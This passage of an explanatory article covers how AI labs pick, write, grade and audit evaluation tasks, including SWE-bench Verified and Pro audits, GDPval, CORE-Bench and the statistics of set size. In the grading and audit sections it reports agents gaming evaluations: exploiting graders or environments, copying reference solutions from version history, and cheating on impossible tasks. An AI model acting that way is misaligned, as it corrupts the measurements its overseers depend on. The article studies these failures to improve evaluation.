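Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, has tried to measure some of these abilities. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 private tasks written by the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who decide what code goes into them. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and defined what they would accept.

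One task is to write a function that handles every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. This solution fails the maintainer's criteria because the warning could end up split between two places if somebody later changed where the function sends its messages. An ordinary test of the program's output would miss the problem, since users would see the same text either way. When the set came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. "Maintainable" here means acceptable to the people who wrote the tasks, and other teams might have different standards.

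Labs also draw tasks from their safety frameworks, documents that list the dangerous capabilities they will watch for. Watkins said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological risk, cybersecurity, and a third category covering research automation and model autonomy. A framework like this makes a lab test for abilities that no customer has asked for or complained about.

The resulting tests can also have uses beyond safety. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to track model autonomy, since coding is a large part of automating research. The test later became a standard measure of coding skill across the industry. Watkins said OpenAI now needs to look more directly at whether models can automate research. Realistic tests of this are hard for outsiders to build because much of the best AI code is proprietary. She said OpenAI probably wouldn't release its own tests.

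A framework's main weakness is that it covers only the dangers its authors thought of. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found safety benchmarks concentrate on known risks and neglect less predictable harms. Logs and open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave can help find the dangers a framework misses.

### What public benchmarks leave out

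Labs keep public benchmarks in their suites partly because everyone else uses them. Glaese said tests are very valuable when their results are easy to compare across the industry and they run quickly without human graders.

The tasks in public benchmarks often differ from the work that users want done. Jain complains that most software benchmarks still focus on fixing bugs, and that Terminal-Bench emphasises puzzles such as finding the best move in a chess position. Microsoft (2026) points out that a high score on SWE-bench does not indicate how a model will handle a company's private code libraries or its team's coding conventions.

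Public benchmarks leave some kinds of work untested, according to a bank's survey. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 benchmarks into 41 work activities from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Activities such as processing information and solving problems had the most benchmarks, while physical and managerial activities had none. These counts may overstate the coverage, because Hudson assigned each benchmark to about four activities on average. The knowledge test MMLU, for example, counted as evidence of skill at "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People".

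Hudson, who works at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, argues that internal tests are hard for a bank to sustain. New models come out quickly, and each must pass security and supplier checks before the bank can test it on internal data. The tests also need updating whenever products or regulations change. He therefore proposes screening models on public results first, then evaluating them internally. A lab that tests its own models avoids most of these obstacles, so it has less reason to rely on public benchmarks.

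### GDPval: choosing tasks by economic value

OpenAI chose tasks more systematically for GDPval, sampling them from occupations that account for a large share of wages. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including manufacturing, health care, finance and government. It assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, and calculated the occupation's total wages by multiplying employment by average pay. It then selected the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector.

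To decide which occupations were mostly digital, the team used GPT-4o to label every task that O\*NET lists for an occupation as digital or non-digital. O\*NET also rates each task's relevance, importance and frequency. The team divided each rating by its maximum and averaged the three to get a score $s_t$ for task $t$. The digital share of an occupation is then

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{digital}} s_t}{\sum_{t} s_t},$$

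and the occupation qualifies if this is at least 0.6. An occupation with two digital tasks that score 0.9 and 0.6, and one physical task that scores 0.5, has a digital share of 1.5/2.0, or 75%. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls the 60% threshold a starting point for the first version.

The method selected 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Only four are in retail, including private detectives. Professionals in each occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work and matched them to O\*NET's list to ensure broad coverage. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in total, and OpenAI published five per occupation. The team estimated each task's value by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The median task takes four hours and is worth about $147, but the most valuable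 is worth over $32,000.

Choosing by wages and GDP leaves out some important work. Teachers aren't on the list, since education isn't one of the nine sectors. Manual occupations don't qualify because they aren't digital, and unpaid work such as caring for a relative has no wages to count. The figures cover only the United States, so another country's would produce a different list.

The set also covers only part of the work in the occupations it includes. Registered nursing qualified as a digital occupation, but GDPval can test only the part of the job done on a computer, such as writing a care plan. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. A lawyer may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right response, but a GDPval task specifies the brief and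 supplies the background.

To test how much this matters, the team rewrote the prompts to leave out details such as where to find the relevant data. The new prompts were 42% as long on average, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In the abstract of the conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) call the tasks "knowledge-work tasks", a more modest label than the original "real-world economically valuable tasks".

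GDPval covers general types of work better than specific tasks. Its published tasks cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities (63%), but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks the team counted (14%). Economic value determines which occupations are included, but not how many tasks each one has. Concierges and software developers have 30 each. GDPval is a reasonable way to find work a lab might otherwise ignore, but its overall score doesn't estimate the share of the economy a model could handle.

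### Who decides

Anthropic tried several ways of organising evaluation work. It found it most effective for dedicated evaluation teams to own the shared infrastructure while product teams and domain experts write most of the tasks and run the evaluations themselves. Anthropic argues that the people closest to users are best placed to define success. It encourages product managers, customer-support staff and salespeople to contribute tasks, using Claude Code to write the necessary software.

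Product teams that write their own tests bring in knowledge that a central team would lack. But each team has an interest in passing its own tests, and an ability that falls between two products may go untested. A central team can look for such gaps if its job goes beyond maintaining the testing software.

Central teams have taken a larger role in the projects that OpenAI has described publicly. The Frontier Evals and human data teams built SWE-bench Verified and GDPval together. They chose what to measure and hired outside professionals with detailed knowledge of the work to check or write the tasks. The contrast with Anthropic may not be real, because Anthropic's advice is mainly about products, while OpenAI's staff were discussing tests of the most advanced models. Both companies probably use both arrangements.

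At Cursor, Nate Schmidt, the engineer who maintains CursorBench, also studies why developers quietly switch away from a model in the middle of a task. His team built the set after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. The top score Cursor reported on version 4.1 was 65.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so models still have room to improve on it.

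### Defining the ability first

Most of these methods start from something concrete, such as a failure or a piece of paid work, but many researchers who study measurement recommend defining the ability first and then writing tasks to match. Their concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In Branford and Kraft's example, an engineer may want to know whether a model is accurate enough at mathematics for a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. They need different tests, and neither can check whether a test is valid without first defining what it should measure.

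*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers choose what to test. The researchers searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used a language model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts read the papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

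A review of benchmark papers found that 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because people disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" means. Just over half of the papers (53%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

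The way benchmark makers select tasks can also undermine validity. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks.

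Some researchers recommend stating exactly what a benchmark covers and excludes, and testing each skill separately. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. A model might fail a problem because it multiplied wrongly, despite sound reasoning. They suggest accepting the answer as an expression such as 17 × 24 and letting software calculate the result, so that a multiplication error can't affect the score.

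The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers each assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, and it couldn't cover labs' private sets. It recorded whether papers followed good practice but didn't test whether the benchmarks that followed it better predicted how models perform in real use.

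### Building up from observed failures

Li and colleagues argue that the choice of what to test should start closer to real use. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. These developers hoped that safety benchmarks would help people compare models and hold companies accountable. But the industry participants said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied instead on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

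The developers also had trouble agreeing on definitions. One who worked on mental health said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He held training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring his experts closer to agreement. Another thought disagreement was useful information because stereotypes differ between parts of the world, and she wanted benchmarks to represent the range of views. If she is right, a single definition may make labels consistent by ignoring real differences between users.

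Definitions can also become outdated. One participant mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older set of harmful health content wouldn't include. But only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The others said they lacked the money, time or incentive, and some didn't know whether anyone was using their work. Li and colleagues conclude that safety evaluation can start with a theory but should then change in response to what happens when people use a system.

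Five people, mostly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, can't show what the whole industry does, but their account fits what Anthropic and Cursor report about product testing, where teams keep adding tasks as they learn how people use their models.

Each approach has a weakness that the other can correct. A team that only collects failures can't tell which cases it is missing, or whether ten complaints reflect one problem or ten, while a team that starts with a definition may carefully measure something that hardly matters to its users. In the web-search example, the team would learn of the problem from a complaint about outdated answers. It would then need a rule, such as "search when the answer may have changed or the model doesn't know it", to find the queries that nobody complained about, and it could use new failures to find where the rule is wrong.

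Definitions matter most when a lab makes a broad claim. A product team that wants to fix 30 failed refund tasks doesn't need to define customer service. If the lab then uses those tasks to claim that its model is good at customer service, it needs to explain what customer service includes and why the tasks represent it.

### Whose interests the choice reflects

Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks reflect the interests and assumptions of the people who make them. Kraft and two colleagues had earlier analysed 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had made most of the popular ones. Branford and Kraft also note that most popular benchmarks test models only in English, and that tests in less widely used languages are often translated or adapted from English ones.

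Branford and Kraft believe that the choice of tests affects how developers build models. Training data is expensive, and a developer has little reason to pay for knowledge about a region if it won't raise any score that people watch. Researchers face the same pressure, since work on a neglected language may bring less recognition than a higher place on a popular leaderboard. Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to argue that this can amount to oppression even when nobody intends harm. The people who set the tests gain influence over the work of everyone else, who must compete on terms they didn't choose.

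Branford and Kraft's account of the incentives is plausible, and arithmetic supports part of it. Suppose a set has 950 questions in English and 50 in Swahili. If a model's accuracy in Swahili falls from 80% to 40%, its overall score drops by only 2 points, which a small improvement in English could hide. But they don't measure how much biased benchmarks have changed what labs train on, and commercial demand would push labs towards widely spoken languages anyway.

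A lab can reply that its internal suite is meant to serve its own users, not to represent humanity. Cursor, for example, has much more reason to test programming than poetry. Li and colleagues lend this view some support, arguing that tests tied to a particular use can reflect the expectations of the people affected better than a universal standard can. Labs also sometimes choose tests on which their own models don't lead. When OpenAI published GDPval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model on it. OpenAI later endorsed SWE-bench Pro as a coding benchmark even though its own models weren't in the lead.

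The reply is convincing for a specialised tool, but less so for a general assistant that a company sells worldwide and describes as safe or good at reasoning. Those claims concern far more people than the lab's most active customers. The lab's records also contain the least information about the people it serves worst. If an assistant works badly in Swahili, many Swahili speakers will stop using it, and their requests and complaints will no longer appear in the logs. A lab that chooses tasks from those logs will then see little reason to test Swahili, unless it asks Swahili speakers to write some tasks.

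## Writing, grading and checking the tasks

After choosing what to test, a lab has to write instructions that everyone understands the same way, and graders that accept every correct answer and reject the wrong ones. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers check a public coding benchmark, but eighteen months later it found dozens of faulty tasks in the version they had approved.

### From an idea to an admitted task

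Anthropic's guide starts with the instruction, which should be clear enough that two experts judging the same attempt independently would reach the same verdict. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves. Suppose the instruction in the refund task is only to "resolve the complaint", and the agent gives the customer store credit. One manager might accept this and another might not, so the task needs rewriting. The team could require a refund in the instruction, or let the grader accept either a refund or store credit. The instruction should also cover everything the grader checks. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for it in one particular place.

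The writer then produces a reference solution and runs the graders on it. If it fails, either the task is impossible or a grader is faulty. If it passes, the graders accept at least one correct answer, but they may still reject others or accept wrong ones. One way to check is an adversarial review, in which reviewers look for ways to pass without doing the work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 very long software tasks, includes one.

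The harness has to restore a clean environment for every attempt and give the agent enough computing resources. If the machine runs out of memory, many attempts fail at once for reasons unrelated to the model. The environment also mustn't contain the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that agents working on SWE-bench Verified found later versions of the code in the project's version history. It also cites Scale AI's finding that models scored about 15% lower when they couldn't reach Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

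Some tasks don't run reliably. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch left out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for this reason, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. A model that solves 350 tasks scores 73.4% out of 477 but 70% out of 500, a difference that can change the ranking of two closely matched models.

### Code, models and people as graders

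The next step is to choose a grader. Anthropic compares the three kinds roughly as follows:

| Grader | Cost | Reliability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Cheap and fast | Same verdict every time | Rejects a correct answer in a form the writer didn't expect |
| Model | More than code | Varies between runs, so experts need to check it | Misjudges quality, or makes up a verdict when it lacks information |
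| Person | Expensive and slow | The standard for checking model graders | Applies the criteria differently from a colleague, or gets tired |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with models where the work needs more flexible judgment, and with people mainly to check the model graders. It suggests letting a model grader answer "Unknown" and using a separate grader for each quality being judged.

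It also advises teams to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the designer didn't think of. Even a check on the outcome can be too rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task because it used a loophole in the airline's policy, which Anthropic says got the customer a better result than the designer had planned. An airline might disagree, in which case the task doesn't meet the two-expert standard.

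Code can grade more kinds of work if the writer changes the question. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Many of the answers were formulas, which have many equivalent forms. So the team gave the agents a value for every quantity in the problem, including irrelevant ones, and asked for a number that would be hard to guess. The team decided against having a model translate each answer into standard notation for an algebra program to compare, because they thought this would add another source of error.

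This made grading simple, but the prompts had to specify every convention that could affect the numerical answer. After the final runs, the team found two prompts that had not done so and changed the grading key to allow for the conventions the agents had chosen.

### Trial runs and transcripts

Before adding a task to the set, the team runs some models on it. Anthropic says that if a leading model fails 100 out of 100 attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. A model with a 3% chance of success would pass at least once in 100 attempts about 95% of the time, so 100 failures mean its true success rate is almost certainly below 3%. This rule works best for ordinary tasks. A set that aims well beyond current abilities should contain some tasks that no model can do yet, and for those the reference solution is better evidence that the task is sound.

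Somebody also has to read the transcripts to see whether the failures were fair. METR found several tasks that asked an agent to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only higher scores. Claude stopped at the target and failed, while models that ignored the instruction did better. The scores alone would have shown only that Claude was worse at these tasks.

Successful attempts need reading too. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs. How a team counts such attempts can change the result greatly. For example, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence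 interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

A team can test for cheating by giving a model tasks that it can't pass honestly. NIST describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

### SWE-bench and the 2024 clean-up

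SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton released in 2023, shows how hard it is to repair an evaluation set that started with faults. Each task pairs a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that resolved it. The model gets the report or request and the code as it was before the change. The grader then runs hidden tests, including some that passed only after the original change and some that already passed and should still pass.

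OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track risk, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. To pass, a solution had to warn that the setting was out of date, using the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

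The 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks. Each reviewer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three people then rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe rating and discarded the task if that rating was 2 or 3, so a single reviewer could remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

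This rule removes some good tasks in order to catch more bad ones. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, three reviewers remove 27% of them. If each misses half of the real faults, all three miss only 12.5%. These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, but three people reading the same plausible-looking test may all miss the same problem.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the gain came from the new set having a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed tasks that nobody could pass.

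### The February 2026 audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes the model's written reasoning, in which it recalled that the web framework Django added the parameter around version 4.1.

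OpenAI then audited the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The remaining 7 had other problems.

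OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because a model struggled with them, and found 82 of them (59.4%) faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

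One of the overly strict tests came from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that Pylint's diagram generator ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. In the user's example, the code marked the variable `a` as text, and the diagram should have shown this.

A developer could fix the problem in several ways, such as changing the existing code that collects variables or adding a new function to read the hints. The original developer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file begins by importing a function with that name. If a model fixes the diagrams but calls its function `read_type_hint`, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, so the model fails without its diagrams being checked. A fair test would generate the diagram and check whether it shows the right type.

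One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that check too much. The original change fixed three problems in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed because they hadn't fixed the other two.

### Testing for memorised answers

OpenAI next checked how many models had seen the answers. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it had memorized, adapting its questions to the replies. A judge model rated each reply for new details about the task. Because GPT-5 had the answer and might leak it in a question, another judge checked the strongest cases for this, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

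The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all three had memorised some of the material. When given a short piece of the task description, GPT-5.2 described a fix. Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the code the fix had removed. Gemini, given only an identifier, produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

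The models may have learned these fixes from the projects' public code rather than from copies of the benchmark, but either way they had an advantage. Canary strings couldn't have kept the projects' code out of the training data, because the projects don't contain any. The probe is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence of how far this raised their scores, because OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks each model had memorised or compare scores with and without them.

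### SWE-Bench Pro and a second withdrawal

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 software projects, divided into public, held-out and commercial sets, and states that people verified all of them. The best models scored below 45% when the set came out. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. Others have adopted the set too, including the Center for AI Safety, whose *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tracks models' scores back to GPT-4o.

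On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews followed.

In one review, AI agents examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish instructions that were too vague from those a competent programmer could work out from the project's conventions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

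In the other, five software engineers studied each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, so that it wouldn't influence them. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the types of fault that the agents had identified. The engineers and agents differed most over tests that check too little and so accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the public set, and the agents in 4.1%.

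The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. A model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. Some broken tasks could also still be passed. A model that passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks passed about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If the engineers' count is right, it passed at least 105.

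Some of these passes probably came from tests that check too little, and others from good guesses about hidden requirements. Models could also copy the reference solution. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May that the test environments included each project's full version history, which contained that solution. The company Datacurve had found Claude reading it there. A reviewer who looked only at descriptions and tests would have missed this flaw in the environments.

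OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July and didn't name a replacement. It blames the source of the tasks. Developers write tests to check the change they have just made, not to define every acceptable solution, and much of what they agree on is left out of the description. Newer sets avoid this by using commissioned, original tasks. Epoch AI describes Datacurve's DeepSWE as 113 tasks written from scratch, with graders that check how the program behaves, not how the model built it. For FrontierCode, the set written by project maintainers, Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, though the company was measuring its own product.

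### Did OpenAI drop the tests it was losing?

When OpenAI gave up the two benchmarks, its models were behind on both. Four days before the first announcement, Willison (2026) reported SWE-bench Verified results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. Claude Opus 4.5 was first with 76.8%, and OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.2, was sixth with 72.8%. The comparison didn't include the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive for OpenAI, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores.

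The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the second withdrawal to 8 July, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, pointed out that the new model scored 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro against 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and suggested that this might explain the timing.

OpenAI's endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro in February is weak evidence in its defence. The host of Latent Space said the company was far from leading on that benchmark, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* had claimed the best score on it weeks before.

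Better evidence comes from other companies. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because models could copy the answers. Datacurve had published its criticism before that, although it was promoting a rival test. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, but Claude Code with Fable 5 still came first with 77. Anyone can also confirm the faults in individual tasks, for example by reading the Pylint tests and seeing the name they import.

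So the faults were real, whatever OpenAI's reasons for publishing them when it did, but a bad result may have prompted it to look for them. If labs mostly investigate tests on which their models do poorly, faults that raise their models' scores will go uncorrected for longer.

### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it, then 95% after one of its researchers, Nicholas Carlini, fixed several problems with the grading and used a less restrictive harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, separates the two effects. Changing the harness raised the score from 42% to 78%, about two thirds of the total gain, and correcting the grading raised it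 from 78% to 95%.

Some of the grading errors came from a sensible precaution. Results can vary slightly between runs, so the developers ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. The usual formula is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average result, $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of runs and $t$ is about 4.3 for three runs. Results of 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2 give an interval from about 95.6 to 96.6. But if all three runs produce 96.124991, then $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The grader then rejects 96.12, which most people would accept.

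The developers had checked their tasks by hand, but the best agents at the time scored only about 20% and rarely got far enough to expose problems that the checks had missed. Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that the developers hadn't expected. They also removed one task because it depended on a dataset that was no longer online.

These corrections make it harder to compare models. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives Opus 4.5 an automatic score of 77.78% and a manually checked score of 95.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Claude Code, has an automatic score of 62.22% but no manually checked score, so some of its answers marked wrong may also have been correct.

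In TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems than it had, because some of the experts' solutions contained subtle physics errors. Chandra and colleagues found the errors when they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with the model's. With 50 problems, each wrong solution had lowered the model's score by two percentage points. Its final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

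The remaining problem was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No model solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their solution involves some play on the wording of the prompt. They kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work from imprecise data. Two physicists might well disagree about whether a different answer should pass.

Checking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. This matters less for TheoPhysEval, because a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong number as an expert by chance. But both could make the same mistake, and some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems. The danger is greater for software tasks. OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that a model struggled to pass, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. The July audit also checked for tests that were too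 lenient, and found some.

### What this means for internal sets

People who had no part in building the benchmarks found many of these faults. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the problems in SWE-bench, Carlini found faults in CORE-Bench, and Datacurve and Artificial Analysis found faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Similar faults in an internal set could last for years.

A lab has some advantages. It can commission original tasks instead of adapting old bug reports. It can also run its strongest unreleased models on the tasks and read all their output, including the reasoning that gave GPT-5.2 away. Olivia Watkins of OpenAI told Latent Space that faults are much easier to find by studying a very capable agent's best attempt than by looking at the task alone. So a set that has passed review needs to be reviewed again when a much better model arrives.

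Strict tests make scores more misleading as a model improves. Suppose an internal set has 500 tasks, 82 of which require the model to guess a name that isn't in the instructions. A model that solves 95% of the other 418 tasks and none of the 82 scores 79.4%. If it improves to 98% of the 418, its score rises by 2.5 points. If it learns to guess half of the hidden names instead, its score rises by 8.2 points, so a team that goes by the score will prefer that change. Mia Glaese of OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had started to measure this kind of guessing.

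To find tasks that reject correct answers as well as tasks that accept wrong ones, a lab needs to review a random sample, including tasks that models pass. If 10% of a set is faulty, a sample of 30 will contain at least one faulty task about 96% of the time, though the reviewers still have to recognise it. After correcting a grader, the lab should rerun it on the saved outputs of earlier models. Otherwise the next model will appear to have improved when only the grading has changed.

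## Setting size, difficulty and weights, and retiring old sets

A set of sound tasks can still be too small or too easy for the decision a lab wants to base on it. The lab also has to decide how much weight to give each ability when models are good at different things, and when to replace a set that has become too easy for them.

### How many tasks a decision needs

The tasks in a set are a sample of all the tasks the lab could have written, and the same model would score somewhat differently on another sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from an unlimited supply, so that standard statistics can estimate how much the score would vary. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is

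$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of the time, the score falls within two standard errors of the model's true pass rate. A model that passes 80% of 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its true rate is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%.

Suppose a lab compares two models that both score near 80%, and treats their results as independent. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.8^2+1.8^2}$, or about 2.5 points. Tests are usually planned to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To meet that standard, the true difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for statistical significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection), or about 7 points. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, rose by only 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

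The lab can do better by giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task:

| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A passes** | 375 | 30 |
| **Model A fails** | 20 | 75 |

Model A scores 81% and model B scores 79% on a set of 500 tasks. They agree on 450, so only the other 50, which statisticians call discordant, affect the difference in their scores. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any discordant task, and the difference between their wins would have a standard error of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7 tasks. That is 1.4 percentage points, so the lab can now detect a true difference of about 4 points. Model A won ten more tasks than model B, but it would need a lead of about 14 for the result to be significant.

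If models differ on a share $d$ of tasks, detecting a true difference of $\delta$ takes roughly $7.85\,d/\delta^2$ tasks, where 7.85 is the square of 2.8. For two models near 80%, the numbers are:

| True difference | Results treated as independent | Paired, 10% of tasks discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 tasks | 310 tasks |
| 2 points | 6,300 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
| 1 point | 25,000 tasks | 7,800 tasks |

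Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks makes sense only for detecting large improvements. If two versions of an agent get different results on 30% of 50 tasks, the team can reliably detect a difference in their scores only if it is about 20 points or more. The team would notice a fix for a serious bug, but not a slightly better prompt.

The formulas also become unreliable on small sets. If a model passes all 30 tasks in a set, the estimated standard error is zero, yet a model with a true pass rate of 90% would also do so about 4% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) therefore recommends other methods for sets with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

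### Related tasks and repeated attempts

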